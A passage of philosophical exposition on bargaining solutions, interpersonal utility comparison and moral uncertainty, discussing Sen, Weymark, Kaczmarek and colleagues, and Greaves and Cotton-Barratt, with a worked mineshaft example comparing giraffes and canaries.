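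Bargaining over more matters at once can reduce the problem. If Ana and Ben bargained over their whole lives, relief from a migraine would probably be a larger part of her range than relief from a headache would be of his. But a person whose life could become only slightly better or worse would still count as much as someone whose life could become wonderful or terrible.

Sen also questioned whether utilities derived from lotteries measure welfare at all, and John Weymark later formalized the argument. Suppose a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Ann in the earlier fruit example. Squaring the expected utility of every lottery would change the strawberry's value to 0.25 without changing how she ranks the lotteries. We can't tell from her choices which number better reflects how good the strawberry is for her.

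Karni and Weymark answer that using the ordinary version is an ethical judgement. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethical principle, not scientific demonstration.

A defender of Armstrong's rule could reply that bargainers don't need to compare welfare. A buyer and a seller can agree on a price without knowing who will benefit more, because each only has to check their own gain. This is a good reply when both sides gain. But it gives Ana no reason to accept a loss because Ben's scaled gain is larger, since that requires comparing her loss with his gain. The reply also supports the Nash solution at least as well as the sum, because the Nash solution gives both sides a gain without using a common unit.

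### Moral theories without a common unit

Comparing units may be even harder when the parties are moral theories. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, let the theories bargain, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt did, and argue that this avoids comparing units. They start from the idea that someone who is unsure which theory is right should give each theory control over a share of their resources equal to their confidence in it. For example, someone torn between funding deworming pills and funding soup kitchens would split the money.

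But splitting resources can be wasteful. In one of their cases, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating people. If she splits her money equally between the theories, half pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories rank buying bed nets to protect children from malaria above this split, and a bargain between them can lead her to buy the nets.

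Another of their cases shows why one might want to avoid common units. A flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. You can block one shaft completely, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If you split your bricks between the shafts, every animal dies. In a variant, 5 giraffes and 11 canaries survive if you block neither shaft. You are equally confident in Peter Singer's view that a canary counts as much as a giraffe and Shelly Kagan's view that it counts a quarter as much.

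The most common approach to moral uncertainty would add each option's value on the two views, weighted by your confidence in each view. But we first have to choose a common unit. The table shows two choices of unit, along with the sum of scaled gains when the default is to split the bricks.

| Action | Sum if a giraffe is worth 1 on both views | Sum if a canary is worth 1 on both views | Sum of scaled gains |
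|---|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 20 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Save the canaries | 25 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Block neither shaft | 23.75 | 47 | 1.575 |

Fixing the value of either a giraffe or a canary favours the other species. The scaled gains don't depend on which value is fixed, and they favour the compromise, as does the Nash solution.

The drawback is that a theory gets no extra weight when it implies that the stakes are high. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person with 51 percent confidence in a theory on which option A is slightly better than B, and 49 percent in one on which A is enormously worse. If we assign 0 to each theory's worse option and 1 to its better one, then weight the theories by the person's confidence, A gets 0.51 and B gets 0.49. The Nash solution with the same zeros and weights is a lottery with a 51 percent chance of A. Neither result depends on how much worse A is than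 B on the second theory.

Many people would want to choose B here, but that requires comparing the theories' units. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out this tension and tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is worse than at least one version of maximising expected value across theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues see an advantage in bargaining because it prevents a theory from dominating a decision just by assigning enormous values to its outcomes.

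Bargaining over many choices at once can restore some sensitivity to stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that, in each choice, priority should go to the theories on which it matters more than the person's other upcoming choices. Suppose a person is equally confident in two theories that disagree about two choices. One theory treats the first choice as nine times as important as the second, and the other theory does the reverse. If each choice follows the theory that treats it as more important, the outcome achieves 90 percent of the possible value according to each theory.

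This requires comparing stakes only within each theory. A theory on which every choice is enormously important would gain no advantage, because scaling removes differences in overall stakes between theories.
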